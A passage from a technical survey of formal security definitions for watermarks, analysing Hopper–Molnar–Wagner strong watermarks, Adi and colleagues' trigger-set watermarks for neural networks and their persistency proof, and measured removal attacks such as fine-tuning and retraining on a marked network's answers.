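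Closeness can also be defined by a game, and test accuracy already has the right form. The challenger draws a labelled photograph, and the stolen network wins if it names the animal correctly. For ten equally common kinds of animal, the trivial probability $\eta$ is 10%. Liu and Zhandry can demand a mark in every program with a non-negligible advantage because the security of the underlying scheme means that nobody can gain such an advantage without the key. Photographs require a larger $\gamma$, because a thief might train a small network alone and reach 60%. No sound detector will find a mark in that network, so an unremovable scheme needs a $\gamma$ above 50 percentage points. If the marked network is right 93% of the time, the guarantee can cover only stolen networks with between 60% and 93% accuracy, and the lower limit rises with the thief's budget.

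Liu and Zhandry also assume that the detector can reset the thief's program to its starting state between games. This is reasonable for a program that comes as a file, such as a set of weights, but less so if the owner can reach the suspect model only through an online service. The service's operator can record all queries and change the model's behaviour when somebody appears to be testing it.

The warning about partial copies applies equally to models. Suppose a thief wants only to detect dogs, and strips the ten-way classifier down to a network that answers "dog" for dogs and "cat" for everything else. The network is wrong about the other eight kinds of animal, so its accuracy is at most 20%. It would count as ruined under any sensible accuracy threshold, yet it may be an excellent dog detector. The owner could add a second game in which the network only has to separate dogs from other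 animals, and require the mark to survive in any network that does well at either task. Adding such games is manageable for ten kinds of animal, but a language model has too many possible uses for anyone to write a game for each.

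## Security defined by distance between objects

Agreement on inputs only makes sense for programs, so a definition for pictures or films has to compare the objects themselves. Hopper, Molnar and Wagner (2006), in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, do this by measuring the distance between them. Their definition applies to any kind of object for which a distance can be defined, including a list of weights. Whether a watermark can meet the definition depends on the distance chosen, where the owner's originals come from, and how far a marked object may be from its original.

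### The ideal detector

The definition starts from a finite set of objects and a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two of them. Two objects are similar if $d(x,y) \le \delta$ for a fixed radius $\delta$. For strings of bits, the usual choice is Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. For pictures, $d$ ought to measure how different they look to a person. Nobody knows how to measure that exactly, so researchers mostly use a distance between Fourier transforms or a comparable approximation.

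Watermarking would be trivial if the detector had access to the owner's records. The owner would add each marked object to a list, and the detector would output "marked" if and only if the suspect object is within $\delta$ of something on the list. An attacker could evade this ideal detector only by moving the object more than $\delta$ away from everything on the list.

The list has to be up to date, but a DVD player that checks discs for a mark may have no connection to the film studio. A real detector has only the key, so Hopper and colleagues want to call a scheme secure if attackers can almost never find an object on which the real and ideal detectors disagree.

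### Why the obvious game fails

The obvious game gives the attacker two oracles, which are services it can call but not look inside. The marking oracle returns a marked version of any object the attacker sends. The detection oracle returns the real detector's answer. The attacker wins if that answer ever differs from the ideal one. Every useful scheme loses this game:

1. The attacker picks an object $O$ and sends it to the detection oracle. The list is empty, so the ideal answer is "not marked".
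2. The attacker sends $O$ to the marking oracle and gets back $O'$, which goes on the list. It is within $\delta$ of $O$, because a mark shouldn't ruin the picture.
3. The attacker sends $O$ to the detection oracle again. The ideal answer is now "marked", because $O$ is within $\delta$ of $O'$.

The real detector has the same key and the same input both times, so it gives the same answer both times, and one of the two answers must be wrong. (Hopper and colleagues leave out step 1, so their attack fails only if the detector flags $O$ before anyone has marked it.) The attacker hasn't removed anything, since it had the unmarked picture all along.

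### The challenge oracle

Hopper and colleagues repair the game with a third oracle. The challenge oracle draws an original from a distribution $D$, marks it, and returns only the marked copy. The rule for judging the detector's answers changes too:

- If the suspect object is within $\delta$ of a copy from the challenge oracle, the right answer is "marked".
- Otherwise, if it is within $\delta$ of something from the marking oracle, either answer will do.
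- In all other cases the right answer is "not marked".

The earlier attack no longer succeeds, because $O$ falls under the second rule. To win by removal, the attacker has to remove the mark from an object whose original it has never seen. Hopper and colleagues compare the attacker to a hacker who can send home movies to a studio for marking and test any film on a DVD player. The studio then releases its own films, and the hacker has to strip the mark from one of them or make a new film that the player identifies as marked.

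A scheme is a *strong watermark* if every attacker within stated limits on time and queries wins with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the terms of the general removal game, the quality loss is the distance, the reference is the marked copy, and the limit is $\delta$. A separate requirement on the owner is that the scheme be $\rho$-preserving, meaning that marking moves an original drawn from $D$ by at most $\rho$, except with negligible probability.

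The third rule goes further than soundness, which covers only objects chosen independently of the key, because it lets the attacker study marked objects before trying to cause a false alarm. In a copy attack, for example, someone copies the mark from one picture onto an unrelated one, perhaps to make a rival's work look stolen. In an ambiguity attack, someone slightly alters an unmarked picture until the detector flags it. Both attacks produce a flagged object that is far from everything the owner marked, so a strong watermark has to resist them.

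The repair works only if originals are hard to recover. An attacker who can compute the original from a marked copy can submit the original, which is within $\delta$ of the copy and for which a sound detector outputs "not marked".

### Random strings under Hamming distance

Hopper and colleagues' Proposition 1 is an impossibility result. Suppose the originals are uniformly random $k$-bit strings, the distance is Hamming distance, and marking changes at most $\delta$ bits. According to the proposition, some attacker that uses each oracle at most once then wins with probability at least $1/2^{\delta+1}$.

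The argument compares two simple attackers. Let $x$ be a random original, $y$ its marked copy, and $N(x)$ the set of all strings within $\delta$ of $x$. The first attacker gets $y$ from the challenge oracle and submits a random string $z$ from $N(y)$. It wins if the detector outputs "not marked", which in a scheme with security $\varepsilon$ happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The second attacker draws a random $x$ itself, without requesting a marked object, and submits a random string $w$ from $N(x)$. Because the list is empty, it wins if the detector outputs "marked", which also happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

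But $x$ and $y$ are close together, so $N(x)$ and $N(y)$ overlap. Strings in the overlap should count as marked because they are near $y$, and as unmarked because they are near a random string that nobody has marked. Let $q$ be the probability that $z$ lands in the overlap. Then

$$\Pr[z \text{ is in the overlap and the detector answers "marked"}] \ge q - \varepsilon.$$

The two neighbourhoods have the same size, so $w$ is exactly as likely as $z$ to equal any given string in the overlap, and the same bound holds for $w$. The detector flags $w$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so $q - \varepsilon \le \varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon \ge q/2$.

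Hopper and colleagues take $q$ to be at least $1/2^{\delta}$, which gives the stated result. The attacker then wins with probability at least 1/4 for $\delta = 1$ and at least 1/2,048 for $\delta = 10$. With $\delta = \log_2 k$, the bound is $1/(2k)$. This is not negligible, even though the radius contains too many strings for an efficient attacker to try them all.

But they assert the bound on $q$ without proving it, and it is false for long strings. For $\delta = 1$, each neighbourhood contains $k+1$ strings, and two neighbourhoods whose centres differ in one bit share only the two centres. So $q$ can be as low as $2/(k+1)$, which is below 1/2 when $k$ is more than 3, and the argument gives only $\varepsilon \ge 1/(k+1)$. For strings of 1,024 bits and $\delta = 10$, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is about 3 in a billion instead of 1 in 2,048.

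When $\delta$ is fixed, the corrected bound shrinks like one over a polynomial in $k$, so a negligible $\varepsilon$ is still impossible. If $\delta$ grows like $\log k$, the bound becomes negligible and the argument no longer rules out a secure scheme. A different attack might restore the original figures.

The same reasoning works for other distances and distributions if an original and its marked copy have symmetric neighbourhoods, these neighbourhoods overlap noticeably, and the attacker can sample uniformly from a neighbourhood. Anyone who wants a secure scheme should look for a setting where at least one of these conditions fails.

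### A metric built to make watermarking possible

Proposition 2 describes such a setting. A secret random table sorts all strings of $2k$ bits into families and numbers the members of each family. Member 0, the family's original, is at distance 1 from every other member, and the other members are at distance 2 from each other. Strings from different families are at distance 3. The radius $\delta$ is 1.

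Nobody can determine a string's family or number from the string alone, but everyone can query an oracle $\Pi$ that has access to the table. $\Pi$ supplies originals and reports distances. Given a string and a number $n$, it also returns member $n$ of the string's family if the string is an original, the original if the string is member $n$, and the string unchanged otherwise.

The owner's key is a random number $K$, and marking an original turns it into member $K$. The only other string within distance 1 of this marked copy is the original. To remove the mark, the attacker has to find that original, which takes either the key or a very lucky guess. Hopper and colleagues show that an attacker with running time $t$ succeeds with probability at most $t^2/2^k$. For $k = 128$ and $t = 2^{40}$, that is less than one in $10^{14}$.

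The scheme needs two small corrections. Its detector flags any string that changes when moved with $K$, which includes every original as well as member $K$. An attacker could therefore cause a false alarm by getting a fresh original from $\Pi$. The detector can exclude originals by also trying a second nonzero number, which changes an original but not member $K$. Marking then needs a correction too, because in the printed version marking a string twice restores the original. An attacker could use the marking oracle to remove the mark, so the owner should return already marked strings unchanged.

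This construction breaks the symmetry condition, because an original has $2^k$ strings within distance 1 (counting itself) and its marked copy has two. It also breaks the sampling condition, because the attacker can't find the marked copy's one neighbour.

Nobody could use this as a watermark, because it depends on $\Pi$ and Hopper and colleagues give no ordinary program that could replace it. Its purpose is to show that no argument can rule out strong watermarks in general without using the details of the distance and the distribution. Random strings with a fixed radius are a counterexample to the opposite claim, that strong watermarks always exist. So a theorem about model watermarks has to specify which distance it uses and which distribution the models come from. Hopper and colleagues left open whether any distance and distribution, however contrived, allow a strong watermark without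 an oracle like $\Pi$.

### Objects without an original

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) gives a positive result for bit strings under Hamming distance, so the distance is not an obstacle by itself. The encoder produces strings that look uniformly random. In the ideal version, the decoder keeps a list of the encoder's outputs and accepts a string only if it differs from one of them in at most a fraction $\delta$ of positions. For any $\delta$ below 1/4, no efficient attacker with access to both the encoder and the decoder can tell the real code from the ideal one. The proof assumes a strong form of the hardness of learning parity with noise, a problem about noisy linear equations in bits.

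This game is close to the one above in which no useful scheme was secure, and it has no challenge oracle to make security achievable. But here the encoder makes each string from scratch, so the attacker has no nearby unmarked original to submit, and the argument from overlapping neighbourhoods has no $x$ to start from. In Hopper and colleagues' terms, the code is not $\rho$-preserving for any useful $\rho$, because its output differs from any given string in about half of all positions. The positive result is possible because the output does not have to stay near an original.

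Definitions based on distance suit generated content. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* has a similar two-sided condition for text, under which a passage verifies if and only if it is close to some response that the attacker saw. Such definitions fit trained models badly, because the owner has already paid for the original model and wants the marked copy to be about as good, so the copy has to stay close to the unmarked original.

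### What a detection oracle adds

Detection queries let an attacker search the neighbourhood of the marked copy for an object the detector rejects. For random strings with $\delta = 1$ and $k = 1{,}024$, an attacker with no detector can submit a random neighbour of the marked copy, which has about a 1 in 1,025 chance of being the original. With 1,025 detection queries, the attacker can test the whole neighbourhood. This must include the original, which a sound detector will reject, so the attack is nearly certain to succeed. Hopper and colleagues observe that, for the same reason, no scheme is secure if the attacker can list all objects within $\delta$ of a given one.

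An attacker can also learn the key from the detector's answers. Some watermarks for image generators are stored in the signs of the random numbers from which the generator starts. An attacker who knows this can push those numbers towards zero until enough signs flip. One defence multiplies the list of numbers by a secret matrix, so that the attacker doesn't know which way to push. Without access to a detector, no efficient attacker does noticeably better than one who adds random noise of the same size. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* shows that an attacker can use detection queries to reconstruct the matrix once and then attack every later image.

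The attacker chooses these queries as a batch, before it sees any answers or receives the image whose watermark it must remove. Hopper and colleagues' attacker is stronger because it can choose each query based on previous answers and continue querying after it receives its target image. The replacement scheme in the diffusion paper uses a fresh transformation for each image. Its security theorem covers only batched queries and compares the attacker with random noise that is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large.

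A detector can also be too tolerant. If it accepts strings that are further than $\delta$ from everything on the list, its answers differ from the ideal ones and, as Alrabiah and colleagues point out, can leak information about the key. To prevent this, they put a random seed inside the encoded message. The decoder recovers the seed, rebuilds the exact string that the encoder produced, and measures the suspect string's distance from it.

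An owner who tests suspect models in private gives attackers few answers to learn from. A public checking service would be much closer to the oracle in these games.

### Non-removable embeddings

Most practical schemes are designed for a weaker goal than strong watermarking, which is to hide a short message in an object so that it survives changes. Hopper and colleagues call the formal version a *non-removable embedding*. The owner embeds messages with one key and extracts them with another, and the attacker receives the extraction key. The attacker can also have messages embedded in its own objects, and can ask a challenge oracle to embed a message of its choice in a fresh original from $D$. The attacker wins by producing an object that is within $\delta$ of a challenge object but from which the extractor fails to recover the right message.

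This attacker is stronger than the previous one in one respect, because it can run the extractor privately as often as it likes. But the definition does not cover false alarms, since it places no condition on what the extractor returns for objects far from everything the owner marked.

Hopper and colleagues show that this omission matters with a construction that takes any non-removable embedding and adds a plain label to every object. The owner writes the message both into the object and on the label, and the extractor reads the label only if it finds no message in the object. The message is as hard to remove as before, but anyone can put it on an unrelated, unmarked object by copying the label.

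The definition also has a trivial solution if marking may move an object arbitrarily far. The owner can replace the object with the message's codeword in an error-correcting code whose codewords are more than $2\delta$ apart. No change of size $\delta$ can then erase the message, but the customer doesn't receive the original object or anything like it. The interesting case is a $\rho$ well below $\delta$, and Hopper and colleagues knew of no strong candidate for it. The nearest result they cite covers only attackers who distort a signal without memory of its earlier parts.

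A non-removable embedding can be made into a strong watermark with help from a trusted third party. The owner encrypts the original and registers the ciphertext. The third party returns a signed serial number, which the owner embeds in the object. To test a suspect object, the detector extracts the serial number, checks the signature, looks up the ciphertext in a published list and decrypts it. It then recomputes the marked copy and outputs "marked" only if the suspect is within $\delta$ of it. A serial number copied into a different object fails this test, because the recomputed copy is far from that object. However, the published list brings back some of the communication between marking and detection that a real scheme was supposed to avoid.

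Another construction needs no third party but requires $\delta$ to be much larger than $\rho$. The owner marks the same object many times with independent keys. If one surviving mark is enough for detection, removal gets harder but false alarms become more likely. Requiring every mark has the opposite effect. Alternating the two rules reduces both errors. Suppose attackers can remove a mark 90% of the time and forge it less than 1% of the time. With twenty marks, any one of which suffices, the removal rate falls to about 12% and the forgery rate rises to at most 20%. Five rounds of alternation then reduce both to about 0.02% or less, but this takes 20,480 marks. Each mark may move the object by another $\rho$, so $\delta$ has to be tens of thousands of times larger than $\rho$.

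### Distance between models

The number of weights that differ, an obvious distance for neural networks, is a poor guide to whether a stolen model is still useful. The neuron reordering used against DeepSigns changes many weights without changing the model's answers, so the stripped model would be far from the marked copy and the theft would count as a failure in the game. Conversely, setting a single bias in the last layer to an enormous value makes a classifier give the same answer to every input. The detector would have to flag this useless model because it is at distance 1 from the marked copy.

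## A removal game for neural networks based on test accuracy

Test accuracy avoids both of these problems because reordering neurons leaves it unchanged, while setting one bias to an enormous value ruins it. Adi and colleagues use it as the closeness condition in their removal game for neural networks. No scheme can satisfy the game as written, and the accompanying proof covers only attackers who have far less time than honest training takes.

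### The game line by line

The game assumes a ground-truth function $f$, which gives each input the label a person would give it. $f$ is undefined for some inputs, such as an abstract picture in a task about animals. Nobody can write $f$ as a program, so the players consult an oracle that returns the true label of any input, like a human annotator who never makes mistakes.

1. The challenger uses the oracle to train a model $M$. It then draws a secret marking key and a public verification key, and embeds the mark to produce the marked copy $M_k$.
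2. The attacker receives $M_k$, the verification key and access to the oracle, and hands in a stripped model $S$.
3. The attacker wins if the detector, Verify, outputs "not marked" on $S$, and if

$$\Pr_x[S(x)=f(x)] \approx \Pr_x[M(x)=f(x)].$$

The scheme is unremovable if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability.

The quality loss is the difference in test accuracy between the attacker's model and the unmarked original. Adi and colleagues don't specify how close the two accuracies must be to satisfy "$\approx$", which matters for at least one real attack. Read strictly, the condition would also make an attacker lose for improving accuracy by ten points, which is surely unintended. The attacker gets the verification key because the owner has to publish it before any dispute, for example on a time-stamped bulletin board. Otherwise an owner could wait for a rival's model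 and invent a key that fits it.

### Why no scheme satisfies the literal definition

Training is efficient, as noted earlier, and the attacker has the same oracle as the challenger. It can therefore ignore everything the challenger sent:

1. The attacker trains its own model with the oracle.
2. It draws its own keys and marks this model with them.
3. It hands in the result.

Because the attacker adds a watermark in step 2, the argument needs only properties that Adi and colleagues themselves require. First, marking must preserve accuracy, so the attacker's model is about as accurate as $M$. Second, non-trivial ownership requires that a key drawn in advance almost never verifies on a model that somebody marks later without reference to it. This applies to the owner's key and the attacker's model, so Verify almost always outputs "not marked" and the attacker wins. No scheme can have both properties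 and also be unremovable under this definition, whatever kind of mark it uses.

Adi and colleagues list retraining among the trivial cases that a definition must avoid, and they note that an attacker with unlimited computing power and labels can always cheat. But the attacker needs only as much computing power and as many labels as the owner had, and the game doesn't prevent the attacker from having them.

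### Triggers in sealed envelopes

The scheme combines a trigger set with cryptographic commitments. To commit to a value $x$, the owner picks a random string $r$, computes $c = \mathrm{Com}(x,r)$ and publishes $c$. The owner can later reveal $x$ and $r$ so that anyone can check that they produce $c$. The commitment is hiding if $c$ reveals almost nothing about $x$, and binding if the owner can't find a different value that also fits $c$. Adi and colleagues use statistically hiding commitments, so even someone with unlimited computing power can learn almost nothing about $x$ from $c$.

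To make the keys, the owner draws $n$ triggers, gives each a wrong label, and commits separately to every trigger and every label. The $2n$ commitments are the verification key. The triggers, the labels and the random strings used in the commitments are the marking key. The owner marks the model by training it to give the wrong labels on the triggers and correct labels elsewhere.

Verify checks three things. The trigger labels must be wrong, because otherwise anyone could commit to ordinary photographs with their true labels and claim ownership of any good classifier. The commitments must open correctly. The suspect model must give the chosen label on all but at most $\varepsilon n$ of the triggers.

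The same $\varepsilon$ is also the maximum error rate allowed on ordinary inputs, so Verify, oddly, tolerates more failed triggers when the model is less accurate. The marked networks for CIFAR-10 were wrong on a little over 6% of test photographs, which makes $\varepsilon = 0.07$ a natural choice. With 100 triggers, Verify then tolerates seven failures, and an attacker would have to cause eight. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the marked networks were wrong about 26% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.27$, an attacker would have to cause 28 failures.

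### How the proof escapes

The printed theorem assumes a commitment scheme, a "strong" backdoor, and a set of meaningful inputs whose size grows faster than any polynomial. It concludes that the construction has all the required properties, including unremovability against every efficient attacker. This conclusion can't be right if a strong backdoor exists, because the retraining attack also works on this scheme.

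The proof avoids the contradiction by limiting the attacker's running time. It assumes that no algorithm can produce an $\varepsilon$-accurate model (one that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of meaningful inputs) within some time $t$, which is much shorter than training takes. It also assumes that the attacker needs only about time $t$, which excludes attackers who retrain.

The other important assumption is *persistency*, which is part of the definition of a strong backdoor. Suppose an algorithm takes the marked copy and, in time $t$, outputs an $\varepsilon$-accurate model without the backdoor. Persistency requires that the same algorithm also output an $\varepsilon$-accurate model in time $t$ when it starts from any other model $N$, however bad. An attacker who can remove the mark could therefore have reached the same accuracy in the same time without the stolen weights.

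The proof then turns a successful attacker $A$ into an impossibly fast training algorithm:

1. Replace the first trigger's two commitments in the verification key with commitments to a trigger from an unrelated backdoor. Since commitments are hiding, $A$ succeeds almost exactly as often as before.
2. Do the same for the other triggers, one at a time. Each swap changes the success probability by a negligible amount and there are only $n$ swaps, so $A$ still succeeds with a verification key that has nothing to do with $M_k$.
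3. Anyone can make an unrelated key. So an algorithm $B$ can take $M_k$ alone, draw a fresh key, run $A$ with it, and strip the mark in about the same time.
4. By persistency, $B$ also produces an accurate model when it starts from a network with random weights.
5. $B$ therefore trains an accurate model from nothing in time about $t$, which contradicts the assumption that no algorithm can.

### How much persistency already assumes

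The commitments matter only in the first three steps of the proof. Without the verification key, the proof would need only the last two, which do little more than spell out the definition of persistency.

If nobody can train an accurate model in time $t$, persistency is equivalent to unremovability against attackers who have time $t$ and no verification key. Steps 4 and 5 show that persistency implies unremovability. Conversely, if no fast algorithm can strip the mark, the "if" part of persistency never applies, so the backdoor is persistent. The proof therefore shows that publishing the commitments doesn't help a thief, but it gives no reason to believe that the mark is hard to remove.

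Another difficulty is that persistency, as Adi and colleagues define it, requires the algorithm's output to be "at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ accurate" on the backdoor, and this phrase has at least three possible meanings.

If the condition means that the model still gives the chosen labels on 93 of 100 triggers, no backdoor could be persistent. An algorithm that returns its input unchanged would meet the condition when it starts from $M_k$, and persistency would then require the same algorithm to turn a useless model into an accurate one, which it cannot do.

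It could mean that the model gives the *true* labels on 93 triggers. The proof suggests this reading, since it refers to triggers that the stripped model classifies correctly. But an attacker who spoils eight triggers and leaves the other 92 alone wins the game, and persistency doesn't apply to this attacker, so step 4 fails. The problem is worse for the abstract pictures in the experiments, which have no true labels. No attacker could meet the condition, so persistency would hold trivially and give no protection.

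The proof covers the attacker who spoils eight triggers only if the phrase means that the model *misses* the chosen label on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the triggers. This is when Verify rejects a model, given an honest key.

The definition also leaves out probabilities, although an attacker who succeeds one time in a hundred breaks the scheme. With these repairs, the theorem that the proof supports is roughly as follows. Suppose that

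- the commitments are statistically hiding;
- no algorithm with the label oracle produces an $\varepsilon$-accurate model in time about $t$, except with negligible probability;
- any algorithm that, in time about $t$ and with non-negligible probability, turns $M_k$ into an $\varepsilon$-accurate model that Verify rejects also produces $\varepsilon$-accurate models with non-negligible probability from every other starting model.

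Then every attacker with running time about $t$ has only a negligible chance of handing in an $\varepsilon$-accurate model that Verify rejects.

The second assumption can't hold for a single fixed task such as CIFAR-10, because an algorithm could have a finished network written into its code. The assumption makes sense only for a family of ever larger tasks, or if $f$ is random.

### Is any backdoor persistent?

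Abstract pictures are a doubtful choice of trigger, because a thief can filter them out. A strong backdoor is supposed to resist even an attacker who can run the algorithm that generates triggers at will, and such an attacker can collect thousands of abstract pictures to train the filter on. *REFIT* (Chen, Wang et al., 2019) describes attacks in which the model answers at random whenever the filter detects an abstract picture. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes, and only about ten of the 100 triggers still get the chosen label. The same procedure wouldn't make a useless network accurate, so if the filter takes much less computation to train than the classifier, the backdoor isn't persistent.

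One can prove persistency if the attacker is limited to a single method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to alter any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, has no effect on it. Gradient descent moves each weight according to how the loss, a measure of error, responds to a small change in that weight. In the altered network the loss doesn't respond to these changes, whatever the loss function, so the weights never move. But an attacker can still train a fresh network on the altered one's outputs. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to pruning, which means deleting some of the network's weights. It derives the attacker's best pruning budget and an exponential lower bound on how accurately the owner can still detect the mark.

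For some tasks, removing a backdoor provably takes few resources. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) study a customer who fears that a purchased model has a hidden backdoor. The customer wants to remove it without finding it, and with fewer resources than training a new model would take. A thief with a watermarked model wants to remove the watermark under the same conditions.

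One of their results covers decision trees whose depth is logarithmic in the number of input bits. Any such tree is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the input bits, with each bit written as $+1$ or $-1$. With 128 input bits, for example, the depth is 7 and every nonzero weight has size at least $1/64$. The thief queries the marked model on chosen inputs and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to list the parities with large weights. If the marked model makes few enough mistakes, they can't change which parities are on the list. The thief then estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples to build a new model. This model depends on the marked one only through the list, which would have been the same without the mark, so no trigger set survives.

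This takes polynomial time, whereas the standard method for learning such trees from random examples takes time that grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. But it isn't a counterexample to persistency as Adi and colleagues define it, because their attacker can ask for the true label of any input. The attacker could run Goldreich–Levin on those labels and learn the tree just as quickly without a stolen model. If the oracle supplied only random labelled examples, a stolen model would make the task much easier and persistency would fail. The result also needs a nearly perfect model. With 128 bits, the theorem allows fewer than two mistakes per million inputs, and no CIFAR-10 network is close to that accurate.

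On the other hand, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the true labels have no structure at all, answers to chosen queries help no more than random examples, up to a constant factor. A thief who can only query the marked model then gains almost nothing over someone who trains from scratch. However, nobody would train a network on such a task, since the label of one input reveals nothing about the labels of others.

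### The experiments of 2018

Adi and colleagues tested a simplified version of the scheme, without commitments, by marking two CIFAR-10 networks. They trained one on the triggers from the start, and it reached 93.81% test accuracy. They trained the other on the triggers only after its ordinary training, and it reached 93.65%. The unmarked network reached 93.42%.

They then tried to remove the marks by fine-tuning, which means training the network further, here on ordinary photographs. They updated either the last layer or all layers, and either kept the last layer's weights or first reset them to random values, which gave four attacks. The network that had learned the triggers from the start kept about the same trigger accuracy under all four. The other network lost more, especially on CIFAR-100 when they reset the last layer and then updated all layers.

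These attackers had as many examples and as many passes through them as the owner, which is enough to train a new network, so they lie outside the theorem, which covers only much faster attackers. Their attacks were also weaker than their resources allowed, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was low. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack that updates all layers, but doubled the learning rate every 20 passes. At 0.001, the rate that Adi and colleagues had used, the attack had almost no effect. The effect became noticeable at about 0.005, and at higher rates the network no longer gave the triggers the labels it had been trained to give. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks marked with five schemes, including this one, and trigger accuracy fell in all five.

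### Winning without the label oracle

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, restated the removal game and won it using less information than the game allows the attacker. They split the CIFAR-10 training images between the owner and the attacker, and gave the attacker no true labels. The attacker used the marked network to label its images, then trained a new network from random weights on those labels. The attack did not use the verification key or the marked network's weights.

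The new network gave abstract triggers the chosen label only 20% of the time, which is above the 10% expected by chance but far below the 93% that Verify requires at $\varepsilon = 0.07$. Shafieinejad and colleagues use a more lenient detector that would let 17 of 100 triggers fail, and the attack defeats that version too. Across the three kinds of trigger they tried on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by at most 3.7 percentage points.

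They present this attack as a refutation of persistency, and it does refute the printed definition, which places no limit on the attacker's running time $t$. The same attack on a useless network would copy useless answers. But the attack took 158 minutes, longer than the 112 minutes the owner took to train the marked network, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about fast attackers.

A second attack comes closer to doing so. It starts from the stolen weights and adds a penalty that shrinks them towards zero until the network's triggers stop working. It then restores the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on labels from the marked network. This attack took 33 minutes to reach the accuracy that the other reached in 158. Both attacks got their labels from the marked network, so the time saved suggests that the stolen weights help a great deal, contrary to what persistency requires.

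This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the experimenters decided when to stop shrinking the weights by measuring accuracy on the triggers, which a real thief couldn't do. They suggest using a classifier that recognises marked networks instead, and one that they trained on 294 small networks for handwritten digits identified all 33 test networks correctly. But a thief who has to train hundreds of networks first is no longer fast. Second, the attack loses accuracy. It takes less than a third of the training time if "$\approx$" allows a loss of 3.7 points. But getting within 0.9 points of the marked network took 190 minutes, longer than the owner's training, so if "$\approx$" allows a loss of only one point, the thief might as well train from scratch.

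### Limiting time, labels or both

The attacks on abstract triggers show how much depends on whether the definition limits the attacker's time, its access to true labels, or both. Suppose a time limit of half the owner's 112 minutes and a label limit of one tenth of the owner's labelled photographs:

| Attack | True labels | Minutes | Accuracy lost (points) | Within time limit? | Within label limit? |
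|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with the oracle | As many as the owner | About 112 | About 0 | No | No |
| Train a new network on the marked one's answers | None | 158 | At most 3.7 | No | Yes |
| Alter the stolen weights, stop early | None | 33 | At most 3.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Alter the stolen weights, continue | None | 190 | 0.9 | No | Yes |

Setting a time limit requires knowing how quickly the best possible algorithm could train the model. Nobody can prove a useful lower bound on that time for photographs, and a faster training method could bring retraining within the limit.

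Lukas and colleagues' survey limits only the thief's labels, because annotation is often the main expense. The commitments would remain safe under such a limit because they are statistically hiding, but the trigger set would be vulnerable because the thief can use the marked network to label as many photographs as they can find. Its labels are right about 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues use this to help attackers with little data of their own. With a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set, plain fine-tuning could remove the triggers, but accuracy fell by about five points. They reduced such losses by adding unlabelled pictures from elsewhere, which the marked network labelled, and by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary accuracy. The extra pictures could even come from a collection with almost entirely different categories. A limit on labels therefore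 also requires a limit on unlabelled pictures or on queries to the marked model.

Limiting both the attacker's time and labels gives the owner the weakest guarantee, because it covers the fewest attackers, but it best matches a thief with a reason to steal. The definition would need a baseline, the best accuracy anyone could reach within both limits without the marked copy. The attacker would win only by producing an unmarked model that clearly beats this baseline. Retraining without the marked copy could then never win, and the vague "$\approx$" would be unnecessary. The 2018 scheme would still fail if the baseline is well below the accuracy that the 33-minute attack achieves, because that attack stays within both limits.

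## Removal as it is measured in experiments

Experiments need specific thresholds where formal definitions use "≈" or a negligible probability. Researchers must decide how much accuracy the attacker may lose, how many matching answers count as a watermark, and how much data the attacker gets. Lukas and colleagues made these choices for eleven schemes in one 2021 study. Later studies chose differently, so the same attacked model can count as a successful removal in one study and a failure in another.

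### The 2021 game

The coin-toss game starts with two unmarked networks, $M$ and $M_0$, both well trained for the same task. The defender marks $M$, the attacker turns the marked copy into a stripped model $M_1$, and the coin $b$ decides whether the defender receives $M_0$ or $M_1$. Verify outputs 1 for "marked" and 0 for "not marked", and the attacker wins if

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Verify}(M_b) = b] \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon.$$

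This $\varepsilon$ is the defender's margin over random guessing, not a limit on lost accuracy. Let $t$ be the probability that Verify flags the stripped model and $f$ the probability that it flags the innocent one. The defender is right with probability $\tfrac12 t + \tfrac12(1-f)$, so the attacker wins exactly when $t - f \le 2\varepsilon$. For example, if $f = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the attacker must reduce the detection rate $t$ to at most 25%.

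As printed, the winning condition doesn't include accuracy, so an attacker could win with a useless network. Lukas and colleagues do list a well-trained model among the attacker's goals, and in their experiments it may be at most five percentage points less accurate than the marked copy. The experiments also replace the coin toss with a simpler test, in which an attack succeeds if the detector recovers less than a threshold share of the owner's message.

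Attackers who alter the stolen weights get a third of the training images, and the owner keeps the rest. Attackers who train a new network on the marked one's answers get all the training images, but without the true labels. Nobody has a time limit, because computing is cheap compared with what a thief might gain. Training a network from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, took about 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost \$43. One of the most effective attacks took 23 hours and cost about \$10. (It starts from a network that somebody else has already trained on other pictures, and the \$10 doesn't include that training.)

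Both sides can also adjust their settings. The owner picks the setting that leaves the best attacker with the least accurate stripped model. A scheme therefore counts as broken only if at least one attack works against each setting the owner could have chosen.

### Choosing a detection threshold

Many papers in the survey gave no method for choosing the detection threshold. Lukas and colleagues generated 100 random keys per scheme and tested them on 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal distribution to the results and set each threshold so that an unmarked network would exceed it 5% of the time.

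For the trigger set of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 15.04%, so 16 matches out of 100 are enough. Simple arithmetic gives about the same threshold, since an innocent network with a one-in-ten chance of matching each label gets 16 or more matches about 4% of the time.

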